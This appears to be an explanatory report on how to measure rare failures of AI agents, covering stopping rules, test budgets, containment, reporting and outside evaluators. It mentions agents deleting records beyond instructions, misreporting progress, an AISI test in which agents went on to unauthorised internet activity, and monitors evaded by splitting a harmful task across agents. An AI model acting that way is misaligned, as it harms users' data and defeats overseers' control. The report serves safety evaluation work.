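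Before the first run, the company should therefore write down the number of attempts and the reasons for which it would stop early. NAAIMES calls this preregistration, and recommends agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before the evaluator gets the model. It also recommends keeping the items used to refine prompts and settings separate from those used for the final result. The 3,000 jobs should therefore exclude any that the company used to adjust its agent.

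An evaluator can use the results to decide when to stop testing, as long as the stopping rule is fixed in advance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from AISI that stops a test when the credible interval, the range that probably contains the true score, is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking. In nine trials of 200 items with ten planned attempts each, it would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points.

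Early stopping is riskier with rare behaviour, so when the estimated score is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times its actual width. The lowest score in the nine trials was about 5%, so they did not trigger this safeguard, and Pilditch tested it separately.

The safeguard may not be enough for the database company. Pilditch's trials required an interval narrower than 5 percentage points, which means an actual width of one point with the safeguard on. A run without failures would reach that width after about 420 attempts, according to a simpler model than optstop's. By then, the company would have had only a 34% chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure. To keep the test going for 3,000 attempts, it would have to set the threshold at about 0.7 points. It would also have to record a deletion as a 1 and a safe job as a 0, because with the opposite coding the score would be 99.9% and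 the safeguard would never apply.

### Solvable tasks and whole transcripts

An impossible job may provoke behaviour that the agent would never show on a possible one, so someone should check that every job in the main test has a permitted solution, ideally by carrying it out. Because customers will sometimes set impossible jobs too, the company should test these as a separate set, in which the right response is to stop and say that the job is impossible, and report each set's rate separately. NAAIMES suggests running a small trial first, which should also reveal broken jobs before they waste much money.

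Comparing the database before and after a job reveals most deletions, but it misses records that the agent deleted and then restored, and deletions that the system blocked, so the company needs to examine the whole transcript. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* makes the same argument about pass@k. Two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress, and a software fault can also distort the rate. A model can read 3,000 transcripts first, and people can then check what it flags and a sample of the rest.

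In the group test, the scorer should read all the agents' transcripts from an episode together. Anderson cites research in which monitors that read each agent's record separately failed when an attacker split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

### Containment

Because the test may produce dangerous behaviour, it has to run separately from real systems. The database company should use copied or invented data and passwords that work nowhere else. It should also cut off internet access and give a named person the authority to stop every run.

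Such precautions can make a test less realistic. AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. It named the systems the agents were not to attack, but according to OpenAI it did not explicitly tell the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. The test began on 25 July, and AISI identified the unauthorised activity on 28 July, after security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detection, so faster detection would probably have helped more than a faster response.

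OpenAI has since promised to review how it and its testing partners agree on scope, internet access, isolation, password handling, monitoring and when to stop a test. Long tests with weakened safeguards need such agreements most, because each attempt gives an agent another chance to leave the test environment.

### What to publish

The database company's report might contain the following, with invented results:

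| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Deleting any record outside the instructions, even if restored |
| Attempts | 3,000 jobs from past customers, one isolated attempt at each, spread over four weeks |
| Limit per attempt | 5 million tokens |
| Result | 3 failures, or 1 per 1,000 (95% interval 0.2 to 2.9) |
| Effect of the limit | 1 failure within 2.5 million tokens, 3 within 5 million |
| Shared test | Deletions in 4 of 60 episodes with 20 agents each; about 1 expected from the isolated rate |
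| Stopping | Number of attempts fixed in advance; no restarts |

The failure rate tripled from 0.03% to 0.1% when the limit doubled, but three failures are too few to show that the increase was real. Even a real increase of this size would fall below the threshold that McFadyen and colleagues use for a rising curve, because its slope is only 0.2 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget and the threshold is one point. For rare behaviour, evaluators should report the ratio of the two rates, with an interval, instead of the difference.

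McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of a curve matter. The high end indicates what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the low end indicates what someone with few resources could achieve. Readers may also want the horizontal axis to show the resources used. METR (2026) notes that these can be measured in money, time or tokens, but that comparing agents with people requires a common unit such as dollars.

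Evaluators should keep detailed records as well as publish summaries. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an unfair comparison often cannot be corrected afterwards unless the original study logged its data in great detail, so they had to run new experiments. They recommend stating exactly which quantity a success rate estimates, and measuring the scorer's errors separately for each model and attack. NAAIMES also recommends recording the model version, the provider that served it and the settings, and keeping the scorer's logs.

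### Are such large budgets realistic?

Tests of 3,000 or even 3 million attempts are relevant to the database company's problem, because its 10,000 customers can together make 10 million attempts a year without any of them doing anything unusual. The objection that no real user makes that many attempts is reasonable when the test concerns an attacker whose account the provider may block.

Every model looks unsafe in a long enough test if testers report only whether a failure ever occurred. Over 10 million jobs, a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts and one that fails once in 100,000 are both virtually certain to fail at least once, but the first would cause about 10,000 deletions and the second about 100. Reporting the failure rate and the number of incidents expected at a stated level of use makes this difference clear. The company still has to decide how many incidents it will accept.

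Cost is the more serious problem. If the company would accept ten deletions a year, it needs a rate of one in a million. Showing this directly takes 3 million attempts without a failure, which would cost $6 million. Importance sampling and forecasts from the worst jobs might reduce the number of attempts needed, but both are largely unproven for long agent runs.

The company may need fewer tests if it adds a safeguard and tests it separately. Suppose a second program has to approve every deletion, and it stops all 300 wrongful deletions that the company stages. Its miss rate is then probably below 1%. The agent's own failure rate is probably below 2.9 per 1,000, so wrongful deletions should get through in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 attempts. Showing this directly would have taken 100,000 clean attempts. The calculation assumes that the program catches real wrongful deletions as reliably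 as staged ones, which may be false if the agent gives a convincing reason for them. Even this rate could mean about 300 wrongful deletions a year, so the company would also want backups.

Falling token prices should make thorough tests cheaper over time, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the largest budget a model can use productively is growing too. If the price of a token halves while the useful budget doubles, a thorough test costs as much as before. AISI points out that budgets too expensive for most people today may soon be within their reach, which is a reason to test beyond what attackers can currently afford.

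### Current practice and official requirements

AISI now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. It is also working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones.

The number of attempts needed to measure ability may be too small to detect rare behaviour. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of several attempts, usually five, so that a single lucky success doesn't count. A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 attempts would meet that standard in only about 1 in 100,000 five-attempt tests.

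Developers differ in how many attempts they test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave attack success rates for up to 200 attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the European Union's code of practice. Its examples of extra compute include flexible token limits in security tests and, in weapons-related tests, pass@5 results, which allow five attempts. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would appear in a set of five only about 0.5% of the time. Anderson considers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report otherwise thoughtful but also faults it for underestimating the danger that many copies of a model will fail together.

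The code of practice is voluntary, but it is the closest thing to an official requirement, and it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and to match the conditions in which people will use it. Evaluation teams must have enough compute for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeat runs. The chapter says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already judged safe.

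The evaluation requirements don't specify a number of attempts, a failure rate to rule out or a confidence level, so a company could run five attempts or 5 million and argue that either was adequate. A test like the database company's would fit into four weeks. In that time, nine agents working around the clock could complete 3,000 two-hour jobs, and about 9,000 agents could complete 3 million. The chapter lists collusion and conflict between models as possible sources of risk, which is a reason to test models in groups, but it doesn't require such tests. An agent that deletes a customer's records by accident would probably fall outside the chapter, which concerns large-scale risks such as weapons and loss of control.

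### Outside assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models over a network connection. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a version with fewer restrictions and the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in this conclusion because it has been preparing to do embedded evaluations. But the argument holds in this case, because most of the agents in the attack used an internal model.

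In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement falls short of the promise.

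Some of the assessors' tasks suit the search for rare behaviour better than others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's existing alignment tests. Such a review could check, with little compute, whether those tests used enough attempts and accounted for correlation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. The agreement allows Apollo to explain publicly what limited its work.

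Six weeks is long enough to run 3,000 two-hour attempts, so whether an assessor can run them depends mainly on compute and access to the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the pilot, warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources. For much rarer behaviour, the records of OpenAI's internal use may be more valuable than any new test, because the company has already paid for those attempts. However, these records cover only the kinds of work that OpenAI's staff give their agents.
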